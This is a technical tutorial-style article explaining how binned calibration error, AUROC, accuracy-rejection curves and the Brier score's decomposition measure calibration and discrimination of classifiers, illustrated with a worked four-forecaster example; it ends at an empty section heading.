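# Calibration versus discrimination: what binned calibration error does and does not tell you about a classifier

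## What calibration and discrimination are

A probabilistic classifier takes a description of a case, such as a patient or a day, and returns the probability of some event, such as cancer or rain. People judge these probabilities on calibration and discrimination. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days that were given a 70% chance of rain. A classifier discriminates if it gives rainy days different probabilities from dry days, and a good one gives rainy days higher probabilities. A classifier can have either property without the other. Binned calibration error (ECE, for "expected calibration error"), the measure that machine-learning papers report most often, concerns only calibration.

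### Stated, true and observed

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The stated probability, S = f(X), is the number the classifier f gives for a case with input X. The true probability, Q = P(Y = 1 | X), is the probability of the event given everything in the input, where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The observed frequency, C = P(Y = 1 | S), is how often the event happens among all cases with the same stated probability. This notation follows *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022). The base rate, P(Y = 1), is the frequency of the event in the whole population.

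The classifier computes S from X, so cases that share a value of S can have different inputs, each with its own Q. C, the frequency of the event among those cases, is the average of their Qs: C = E[Q | S]. A classifier is calibrated if C equals S at every stated probability it uses. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the same condition.

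Calibration is a property of groups of cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a cancer-risk classifier that gives 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer, so it is calibrated at 0.6. But the group could consist of two equally large parts, one in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do. In that case, 0.6 need not be the true probability for anyone in the group.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that this confusion is common in the literature, partly because authors give the right formula and then paraphrase it loosely. For example, *TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration error, gives the standard formula but describes it informally as the prediction coinciding with the actual probability "for all inputs". If "actual probability" means Q, that property is far stronger than calibration, and hardly any calibrated classifier has it.

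We settle for the weaker claim of calibration mostly because nobody can observe Q. A patient either develops the disease or does not, and that single outcome is very little evidence on whether 0.6 was the right number. Some have doubted that a true probability for a single case means much at all. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid considered the proposal that the "true" chance of rain on a given day is the frequency of rain on all days identical to it in every relevant respect. He doubted that anyone could pick out such days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on which they were. Calibration avoids this problem because estimating C requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes. In machine learning, Q is well defined because the input X fixes which respects are relevant. But Q still depends on X, so adding a blood test to the patient's record changes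 it.

Recent papers call this property first-order calibration because it concerns only the first moment of a distribution, its mean. The mean of Q within each pool must equal S, but the spread of Q around that mean is unrestricted. Muralidharan and Najmi (2015) drew an early version of this distinction in *Second Order Calibration*, which dealt with click rates for search advertisements at Google. Ordinary calibration replaces an advertisement's score with the average click rate of advertisements that have similar scores, and they also wanted the spread of click rates around that average. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with coins. A predictor may give heads 50% because the coin is fair, or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. It is first-order calibrated in both cases, but 50% is the true probability only for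 the fair coin. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to the whole distribution of Q within a pool. Binned calibration error conventionally estimates first-order calibration, the older and weaker property, as *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) notes.

### Four forecasters

A small example helps distinguish calibration from discrimination. There are 1,000 cases, 500 of type A and 500 of type B. The true probability of the event is 0.9 for type A and 0.1 for type B. For simplicity, we assume the event happens in exactly 450 of the A cases and 50 of the B cases, so the base rate is 0.5. Four forecasters each state a probability for every case.

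| Forecaster | S for type A | C at that S | S for type B | C at that S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Forecaster 1 gives every case a probability of 0.5, so all 1,000 cases land in one pool. The event happens in half of them, so Forecaster 1 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows the base rate. Forecaster 2 is also calibrated, but it gives each case its true probability, which is the best any forecaster can do with this input.

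Forecasters 1 and 2 disagree about every case, yet both are calibrated. Gopalan and Hu make the same observation about weather. One calibrated predictor may put the chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, because they average over different sets of days. Likewise, a type A case belongs to a pool of 1,000 for Forecaster 1 and a pool of 500 for Forecaster 2.

Forecaster 3 distinguishes the two types and adjusts its probabilities in the right direction for both, but not nearly far enough. When it states 0.6, the event happens 90% of the time. This underconfidence is a failure of calibration only.

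Forecaster 4 separates the two types of case perfectly but assigns their probabilities the wrong way round. The event nearly always happens in cases given a probability of 0.1 and almost never happens in cases given 0.9.

Discrimination is easiest to see by comparing the cases where the event happens with those where it doesn't. The event happens in 500 cases, of which 450 are type A, and doesn't happen in another 500, of which 50 are type A. So Forecaster 2 gives 0.9 to 450 of the cases with the event and to only 50 of those without it. Forecaster 3 gives 0.6 to the same cases and discriminates equally well. Forecaster 1's forecasts are distributed identically in the two groups. Forecaster 4 reverses the pattern, giving its higher number, 0.9, to 50 of the cases with the event and 450 of those without it.

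Meteorologists distinguish between resolution and discrimination, and Forecaster 4 performs differently on the two. The website *Forecast verification*, maintained by weather forecasting practitioners, defines resolution as the ability to sort events into subsets with different frequencies. According to the site, a forecast system can have resolution even when its forecasts are wrong. Forecaster 4 has as much resolution as Forecaster 2. The site defines discrimination as forecasting an outcome more often when that outcome occurs than when it does not, and by that standard Forecaster 4 does as badly as the example allows.

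The four forecasters also differ in how much an outsider can improve their forecasts. Someone with a record of past cases could turn Forecaster 3's forecasts into Forecaster 2's by replacing 0.6 with 0.9 and 0.4 with 0.1, and could do the same for Forecaster 4 by swapping the two numbers. This kind of correction doesn't help with Forecaster 1, because every corrected forecast would be 0.5. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that reliability, their word for calibration, and resolution are independent attributes, and that statistical correction can in principle enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution. In practice, the correction needs enough past cases at each stated probability to estimate C accurately.

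### From weather forecasting to machine learning

The distinction comes from people who scored weather forecasts. The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and according to the history *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, no other field had such large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail. Such records let one plot the frequency of rain against the stated probability and check whether the points lie near the diagonal, where the two are equal. Dawid reported that experienced forecasters were fairly well calibrated by this test, but warned that this did not make their forecasts good, since a forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would also be calibrated. He noted, however, that people had often treated calibration as a minimum requirement for a forecaster.

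DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, named the missing property refinement and defined it for comparing calibrated forecasters. They describe a forecaster by two functions: how often the forecaster states each probability x, and how often it rains when the forecaster states x. Calibration constrains only the second function. Calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if someone with only A's forecasts and a random device could produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. Forecaster 2 is more refined than Forecaster 1 because anyone can replace Forecaster 2's forecasts with 0.5 every time, but no random device can turn a list of 0.5s into calibrated forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1.

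The constant forecaster is at the bottom of this ordering, and a forecaster who states only 0 and 1 and is always right is at the top. (Forecaster 2 falls short of the top because the types in the example don't fully determine the outcome.) The ordering is partial, so in some pairs neither forecaster is more refined. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, points out that when one of two calibrated experts is more refined, a person who must choose between them will prefer that expert whatever the decision at stake. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that refinement shows expertise and that a calibration score should not be used to test for it at all, because a forecaster can always make the score arbitrarily small.

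Machine learning took up calibration for a narrower purpose. According to Muralidharan and Najmi's account of earlier work, researchers around 2000 had classifiers that sorted cases well but produced bad probabilities, and they used calibration to correct the probabilities after training. By 2006, calibration had turned boosted trees, a popular kind of classifier, into excellent probability estimators. Before calibration, all these classifiers were versions of Forecaster 3. When a classifier is known to sort well, calibration is the natural thing left to check, which is perhaps why people came to treat a number that measures only calibration as a measure of how good the probabilities are.

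### More than two classes

A rain forecaster gives one probability, while an image classifier gives one for each possible label, and these add up to 1. We could therefore ask whether any of several different quantities is calibrated.

The least demanding option is to look only at the top answer, the label with the largest probability. The event becomes "the model's answer is right", and the stated probability is called confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives a simple example in which a model with confidence 0.7 on each of ten inputs should get seven right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues observe that looking only at the top answer reduces the problem to a binary one. Everything above therefore still applies, with the model's own accuracy as the base rate.

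Class-wise calibration applies to the probability of every label, not only the top one. For example, among all inputs for which the model gives a particular label a probability of 0.2, one in five should have that label. Suppose a model gives each picture in a set of ten the probabilities 0.1 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.7 for toad. If seven show toads and three show cats, the top answer is calibrated on this set, but the model is not class-wise calibrated because cats appear three times as often as predicted and dogs never appear.

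The strictest version, joint calibration, requires that among inputs given the same vector of probabilities, every label appears as often as the vector states. A class-wise calibrated model can still fail this requirement because errors can cancel between vectors. In the following example, the model assigns each vector to ten pictures.

| Stated for cat, dog, toad | Cats | Dogs | Toads |
|---|---|---|---|
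| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

No row gives the right probability for cat or dog. But when we pool the twenty pictures given a 0.2 probability of cat, four are cats, which matches the prediction. The same check succeeds for every other label and probability in the table.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues rank joint calibration as the strictest of the three notions, followed by class-wise calibration and then calibration of the top answer. The ranking has one small exception. Joint calibration implies the other two, but class-wise calibration guarantees a calibrated top answer only where the top probability is above one half. Below that, a class can get the same probability as the top label for one image and as a runner-up for another, and the errors in the two cases can cancel.

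The stricter notions also need more data, since few inputs receive the same probability vector, so the field mostly works with the weakest, top-answer calibration. Pavlovic describes it as the most common notion in machine learning, and the usual binned calibration error uses only the largest probability for each input. In Pavlovic's example of what this misses, two models classify the same picture, which may show a person, an animal or no creature. Both give "no creature" the same top probability but divide the remainder differently between person and animal. The usual calculation treats the two outputs as the same, though a self-driving car might have good reason to act differently on them.

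## How binned calibration error and AUROC are computed

Calibration compares the stated probability S with the observed frequency C, but C can rarely be read directly from a test set. A neural network may give only one picture a confidence of 0.9312, so the frequency at that value can only be 0 or 1. Binned calibration error avoids this problem by pooling cases with similar stated probabilities. Discrimination is easier to measure because its usual measure, AUROC, only requires comparing pairs of cases.

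### Binned calibration error

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, defined expected calibration error for classifiers with two classes. They sorted the test cases by stated probability and split them into ten bins. In each bin they took the mean stated probability and the fraction of cases in which the event had happened. ECE is the average absolute gap between these two numbers, and each bin counts in proportion to the cases it holds:

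ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |s_b − c_b|

Here n is the number of test cases, n_b is the number in bin b, s_b is the mean stated probability in that bin, and c_b is the observed frequency in that bin. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and its confidences fall into three bins.

| Mean confidence | Cases | Right | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 440 | 0.88 | +0.07 | 0.035 |
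| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column sums to 0.06, which is the ECE. Averaged over all questions, the gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy is six percentage points.

The table applies the formula to the model's top answer, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) does. That paper uses bins of equal width, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen bins as a common choice. Some researchers prefer bins with equal numbers of cases, which *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues) found to give less biased estimates.

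The name ECE therefore covers two measures, and they can disagree about the same forecaster. Suppose someone states 0.9 for half of all cases, where the event happens 80% of the time, and 0.1 for the other half, where it never happens. The version for two classes compares 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.1 with 0, which gives an ECE of 0.1. In the top-answer version, the forecaster answers "event" in one half and "no event" in the other, always with confidence 0.9, and is right 80% and 100% of the time. All the cases land in one bin with an accuracy of 90%, and the ECE is 0. (For the four forecasters of the running example, the two versions happen to agree.)

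A reliability diagram, used by weather forecasters, plots observed frequency against stated probability, with one point (s_b, c_b) for each bin. In the example, the points (0.95, 0.88) and (0.75, 0.70) lie below the diagonal, where the model is overconfident, and (0.55, 0.60) lies above it, where the model is underconfident. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that one model can be overconfident at some values and underconfident at others. ECE cannot show this because it discards the sign of each bin's gap between s_b and c_b.

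Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers. LeNet, a small, older network, had an average confidence that closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They also warned that a reliability diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so they printed a histogram of the confidences above each one. In the example above, the point for the 200 least confident answers looks just as important as the point for the 500 most confident.

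### Other ways to combine the gaps

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, max_b |s_b − c_b|, which is 0.07 in the example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters most. It does not weight bins by size, though, so a bin with three cases can determine the result.

Root-mean-square calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

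RMSCE = √( Σ_b (n_b / n) × (s_b − c_b)² )

In the example, this is √(0.5 × 0.0049 + 0.3 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.0025) = √0.0037, or about 0.061. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is never smaller than ECE. It is also never larger than the maximum gap. Here it barely differs from ECE because the three gaps are similar in size.

Sun and colleagues relate the squared version to the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which statisticians use to check logistic regressions. The test also squares the difference between observed and expected counts in each bin, but it divides by the expected count rather than the bin size. The choice of divisor matters a lot when confidence is near 0 or 1. In the bin with a mean confidence of 0.95, the expected number of mistakes in 500 answers was 25, and the model made 60. That bin contributes about 52 to the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, while the other two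 bins together contribute about 6. ECE treats a gap of 0.07 the same at every confidence level, even though at 0.95 it means more than twice as many mistakes as expected.

An even simpler summary is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The mean confidence in the example is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.81, and the model got 770 of 1,000 questions right, so the difference is only 0.04. This is the ECE sum without the absolute values, 0.035 + 0.015 − 0.010, so the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two.

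The size of this difference can never exceed ECE, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

|mean confidence − accuracy| = |Σ_b (n_b / n)(s_b − c_b)| ≤ Σ_b (n_b / n) |s_b − c_b| = ECE

For any choice of bins, a model's ECE is at least the absolute difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy, so those two published averages give a lower bound on ECE. ECE equals this bound when the gaps in all the bins have the same sign. For example, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a model that answered all 108 test questions correctly with a mean confidence of 0.786. No bin can be overconfident if every answer is right, so the model's ECE is 0.214 with any bins.

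How much cancels in practice depends on the model. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) split the confidences of image classifiers into 100 bins. Confidence was at least as high as accuracy in 95 bins on one data set and 80 on another, so for such networks ECE mostly reflects overconfidence. For Forecasters 3 and 4, the differences cancel completely. Their average forecast equals the base rate of 0.5, so the simple difference is zero for both, but their calibration errors are 0.3 and 0.8.

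### AUROC by counting pairs

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random positive case has a higher stated probability than a random negative case, with a tie counting as one half. A positive case is one in which the event happened. On a test set, AUROC is the average score over all pairs of one positive and one negative case, where a pair scores 1 if it is in the right order, one half if it is tied and 0 if it is in the wrong order (*When, Not How Much*, 2026).

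The 500 positive and 500 negative cases in the running example make 250,000 positive–negative pairs. Forecaster 2 gives 0.9 to 450 of the positive cases and 50 of the negative ones, so it puts 450 × 450 = 202,500 pairs in the right order and 50 × 50 = 2,500 in the wrong order, and ties the other 45,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (202,500 + 22,500) / 250,000 = 0.9. Forecaster 3 orders every pair the same way, so its AUROC is also 0.9. Forecaster 4 reverses every pair that is not a tie, which gives 0.1, and Forecaster 1 ties every pair, which gives 0.5.

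| Forecaster | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Neither column singles out Forecaster 2, which is one reason to use scores such as the Brier score that reward both properties.

AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. If h is a strictly increasing function, then h(S) is larger for the positive case exactly when S is, so every pair keeps its value. *proxymate* (2026) gives this proof but states the result too broadly, for any strictly monotone function. The function h(s) = 1 − s is strictly monotone, but it turns Forecaster 2 into Forecaster 4 and changes the AUROC from 0.9 to 0.1. AUROC stays the same however far a strictly increasing function moves the probabilities. For example, a forecaster who stated 0.52 for type A and 0.51 for type B would still have an AUROC of 0.9, with a calibration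 error of 0.395.

Two kinds of adjustment can change AUROC even though they look harmless. One is a function that is flat in places, which turns different values into ties. The other is a separate adjustment for each group of cases, such as each hospital. *When, Not How Much* notes that this preserves the order within each group but not necessarily in the pooled data.

Naeini and colleagues showed on simulated data that a classifier can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. A support vector machine suited to the data reached an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.99, but its ECE was 0.14. Isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing function to the outcomes, cut the ECE to 0.00 and left the AUROC at 1.00. A second support vector machine, which could only draw a straight boundary and so did not suit the data, had an AUROC of 0.50. Replacing its scores with the observed frequency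 in each bin raised the AUROC to 0.84. The frequencies did not rise steadily with the scores, so the replacement changed the order of the cases.

### The ROC curve and the calibration curve

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as a threshold falls from 1 to 0. At each threshold, every case with a stated probability above it is flagged. The hit rate is the share of positive cases flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative cases flagged. For Forecaster 2, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 flags the type A cases, which gives a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. The curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.9) and then straight to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.9.

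The slope of the curve is closely related to C. When the threshold drops past a stated probability, the curve rises by the share of all positive cases found there and moves right by the share of all negative cases. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give the resulting formula, in which π is the base rate:

slope = ((1 − π) / π) × C / (1 − C)

With π = 0.5, the slope equals the odds of the event. Forecaster 2's curve has slope 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 over the type A cases and 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9 over the type B cases. Each slope, combined with the base rate, gives C. The ROC curve and the base rate therefore determine the heights of the points in the reliability diagram, but not their horizontal positions, because the curve doesn't record the probabilities the forecaster stated. Forecasters 2 and 3 have the same ROC curve, and their reliability diagrams have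 points at the same two heights but in different horizontal positions. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the ROC curve, the distribution of stated probabilities and the base rate together determine the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, and therefore the reliability diagram.

They also prove that the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, exactly when C never falls as S rises. (Machine-learning papers such as *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) call this shape convex.) Forecaster 4's curve has slope 1/9 first and then 9, so it lies below the diagonal. Where an ROC curve isn't concave, cases with higher stated probabilities had the event less often than some cases with lower ones, which can easily happen by chance in a small sample.

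In Gneiting and Vogel's toy data, twelve cases have seven different scores, and the observed frequencies go up and down as the score increases. Pooling neighbouring scores until the frequencies never fall leaves four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This makes the ROC curve concave and raises the AUROC from 28/36 to 29/36 on the same twelve cases.

### What a value of AUROC depends on

Forecaster 2 states the true probability of every case and still gets an AUROC of only 0.9. No forecaster with the same input can do better. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) proves this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. At any given false alarm rate, flagging the cases with the highest true probabilities gives the highest possible hit rate, so the ROC curve of Q is nowhere below any other. The gap between 0.9 and 1 comes from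 uncertainty that the input cannot resolve. Gneiting and Vogel propose verbal labels for AUROC values, such as "strong" for 0.85 to 0.95 and "weak" for 0.50 to 0.65. Such labels depend on the problem as much as on the classifier, since on some problems even the best possible forecaster would be rated "weak".

AUROC also depends on which cases are in the test set. If Forecaster 2 saw only type A cases, it would state 0.9 every time and remain calibrated, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5. For calibrated forecasters, a short calculation shows what matters. Take two random cases with stated probabilities S and S′, where S is the higher. The chance that only the first is positive is S(1 − S′), and the chance that only the second is positive is S′(1 − S). The difference is S − S′. Averaging over all pairs and dividing by the chance that a pair contains one positive and one negative case gives

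2 × AUROC − 1 = E|S − S′| / (2π(1 − π))

So the AUROC of a calibrated forecaster depends only on the base rate and how spread out its stated probabilities are. For Forecaster 2, the stated probabilities of two random cases differ by 0.4 on average. Dividing this by 0.5 gives 0.8, which again corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9. The base rate can greatly affect the AUROC. If risks are spread evenly over a range of 0.02, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.668 when the average risk is 0.01 and 0.507 when it is 0.5. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) reports the same two values for evenly spread risks with those averages.

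This makes it hard to interpret a drop in AUROC when a hospital tests a model developed elsewhere. *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2020) gives an example of a calibrated model with a single predictor and an AUROC of 0.740. In a new population where the predictor's standard deviation is half as large, the model is still calibrated but its AUROC is 0.641. In another population, the predictor varies as much as before but is only half as strongly related to the outcome. The AUROC is again 0.641, but the model is now overconfident.

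To tell the two situations apart, they compute the ROC curve that a calibrated model would have on the new patients. Each patient with stated probability S counts as a fraction S of a positive case and 1 − S of a negative one, so the calculation requires no outcomes. This curve and the real one drop together in the population with more similar patients, but only the real one drops in the population with the weaker predictor. For Forecaster 3, the method gives an expected AUROC of 0.6 against an actual 0.9, which shows that the forecaster is miscalibrated. Matching curves alone do not establish calibration, because the average stated probability must also match the base rate.

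Some changes in the mix of cases do not affect AUROC. Suppose we keep all 500 negative cases and a random tenth of the positive ones. Forecaster 2's AUROC remains 0.9 because the remaining positive cases have the same distribution of stated probabilities as before. But the event now happens in only 45 of the 95 cases with a forecast of 0.9, and the calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.15. Studies that collect a fixed number of sick and healthy patients can therefore estimate AUROC correctly, but their calibration figures do not apply to the general population.

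### Ranking classes and ranking answers

So far, the positive cases have been those in which the event happened. Researchers who study language models more often measure whether confidence is higher for the model's right answers than for its wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines AUROC this way, with right answers as the positive cases. Both versions are usually called AUROC, though some papers call the second "type-2 AUROC" or AUROC2.

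The AUROC for the event and the AUROC for right answers can differ widely for the same forecaster. Forecaster 2 predicts the event for type A and no event for type B, with a confidence of 0.9 in both, and it is right 90% of the time in both. Its AUROC for the event is 0.9, but its AUROC for right answers is 0.5 because its confidence is the same on its 100 mistakes as on its right answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes a hypothetical model whose confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly but is miscalibrated. The model is right on 80% of questions and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its AUROC for right answers is 1.0, while its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

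AUROC is hard to compare across models because each model makes different mistakes. Cacioli tested four small open-weight models on 5,000 trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the words in an answer as the confidence. (AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so they don't need to be converted to probabilities.) The most accurate model, which got 63% right, had the lowest AUROC, 0.760, while the least accurate, which got 48% right, had the highest, 0.847. This doesn't mean the less accurate model is better, since a model that misses easy questions may make mistakes that are easier to spot. AUROC is undefined for the medical model because it made no mistakes.

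Grading errors can also change AUROC. In an earlier version of the study, Cacioli's automatic grader marked many right answers wrong because they appeared inside longer sentences. Correcting this raised one model's accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its AUROC from 0.855, the best of the four models, to 0.792, the third best. AUROC also depends on the choice of questions. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 language models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Claude Opus 4.1 had an AUROC of 0.838 on applied subjects and 0.615 on factual ones.

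Singh and colleagues argue that ECE is linked to the AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correctness. They start from the case where every bin is overconfident, so that ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, and then replace accuracy with an expression that rises with AUROC. This substitution is wrong because the expression gives the average accuracy of guessing which answers are right by applying various thresholds to the confidence, not the share of answers that are right. A model that always states 0.95 confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.5, but the formula gives an ECE of 0.45.

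Their experiments also show that ECE can improve while AUROC gets worse. When they trained a network with label smoothing, which softens the training labels to discourage extreme probabilities, its ECE improved from 4.80% to 3.93%, but its AUROC fell from 90% to 78%.

### Accuracy-rejection curves

People often want to rank answers so that they can act on the confident ones and pass the rest to a human. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how well that would work by plotting accuracy on the remaining cases against the share of cases rejected (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010, *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*). In the example with three bins, accuracy on all 1,000 questions is 77%. Rejecting the 200 least confident answers raises it to 650/800, or about 81%, and rejecting the next 300 raises it to 88%. Every curve ends at 100% accuracy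 with all cases rejected, but this is a convention, since no answers remain at that point.

The accuracy-rejection curve, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences, so it contains no information about calibration. But it also reflects the model's accuracy before any predictions are rejected, which AUROC does not. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of language models that process audio, reports both for this reason, using AUROC to measure error detection and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve to measure practical usefulness.

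*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that a higher AUROC does not always come with a larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve, even between equally accurate models. Suppose two models each get eight of ten questions right. The first is wrong on its most and least confident answers, and the second is wrong on its fifth and sixth most confident. Both have an AUROC of 0.5. The area, computed here as the average accuracy when keeping the top one, two, three and so on up to ten answers, is about 0.70 for the first model and 0.85 for the second. The first model does worse because its most confident answer is wrong, and that mistake counts however few answers the user keeps.

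The area under an accuracy-rejection curve is also an imperfect way to compare two models, because their curves can cross. On one of Nadeem and colleagues' synthetic data sets, a support vector machine was right on about 87% of all cases and a random forest on 85%, but the random forest was more accurate once both rejected half the cases. Nadeem and colleagues recommend using the curves themselves to choose either the classifier with the highest accuracy at the rejection rate the user can accept or the one that reaches the required accuracy with the fewest rejections.

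## How a scoring rule splits into calibration and discrimination

Forecaster 2 is the best of the four forecasters, but neither calibration error nor AUROC alone is enough to identify it. A proper scoring rule is enough, because it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. The total penalty splits exactly into a part for each.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a penalty. The Brier score of a single forecast is (s − y)², where s is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the penalties for the same forecast are 0.105 and 2.303. Some authors reverse the sign and treat the score as a reward, but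 here lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

A rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other number does worse. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty for stating s is

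q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²
= (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on s, and (s − q)² is zero only when s = q. For log loss, the expected penalty is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), and setting its derivative to zero again gives s = q.

Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute error |s − y| and the true probability is 0.9. The average penalty is 0.18 for stating 0.9 but only 0.10 for stating 1, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. The meteorologist Glenn Brier already saw the importance of avoiding this incentive in 1950, as Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

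### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into three terms. Murphy's derivation was long, but the two lines above already do most of the work. Take all the cases with the same stated probability s. The event happens in a fraction c of them, so their mean penalty is the same expression with c in place of q, namely (s − c)² + c(1 − c). Averaging over all cases gives

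Brier = E[(S − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

The mean of C is the base rate π, so E[C(1 − C)] = π − E[C²] = π(1 − π) − E[(C − π)²]. Substituting this gives Murphy's formula:

Brier = E[(S − C)²] − E[(C − π)²] + π(1 − π)

The calibration term, E[(S − C)²], is the mean squared gap between the stated probability S and the observed frequency C. Meteorologists call it reliability, although a larger value means a less reliable forecaster. The resolution term, E[(C − π)²], is the variance of the observed frequencies around the base rate π, and it lowers the score. The uncertainty term, π(1 − π), is the same for every forecaster on the same cases.

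Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to get the three terms. It compares the scores of three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, the same forecasts with each stated probability replaced by its observed frequency, and a constant forecast of the base rate. The calibration term is how much the replacement improves the score. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant one, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

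| Forecaster | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Forecaster 3 has a better Brier score than Forecaster 1, even though its ECE is 0.3 and Forecaster 1's is 0. Forecaster 3's underconfidence adds 0.09 to its Brier score, but separating the two types subtracts 0.16. A forecaster who stated 0.51 for type A and 0.49 for type B would still score slightly better than Forecaster 1. Forecaster 4 also separates the types, but its calibration term is so large that it scores far worse than a forecaster with no information.

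ECE doesn't determine how much miscalibration raises the Brier score, because the Brier score squares the gaps. Suppose a forecaster states 0.3 for type A and 0.1 for type B. The gaps are 0.6 and 0, so the ECE is 0.3, the same as Forecaster 3's, and the resolution is still 0.16. But the calibration term is 0.18 and the Brier score is 0.27, worse than Forecaster 1's. In general, the calibration term is at least the square of the true calibration error and at most the true calibration error itself.

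### Calibration loss and refinement loss

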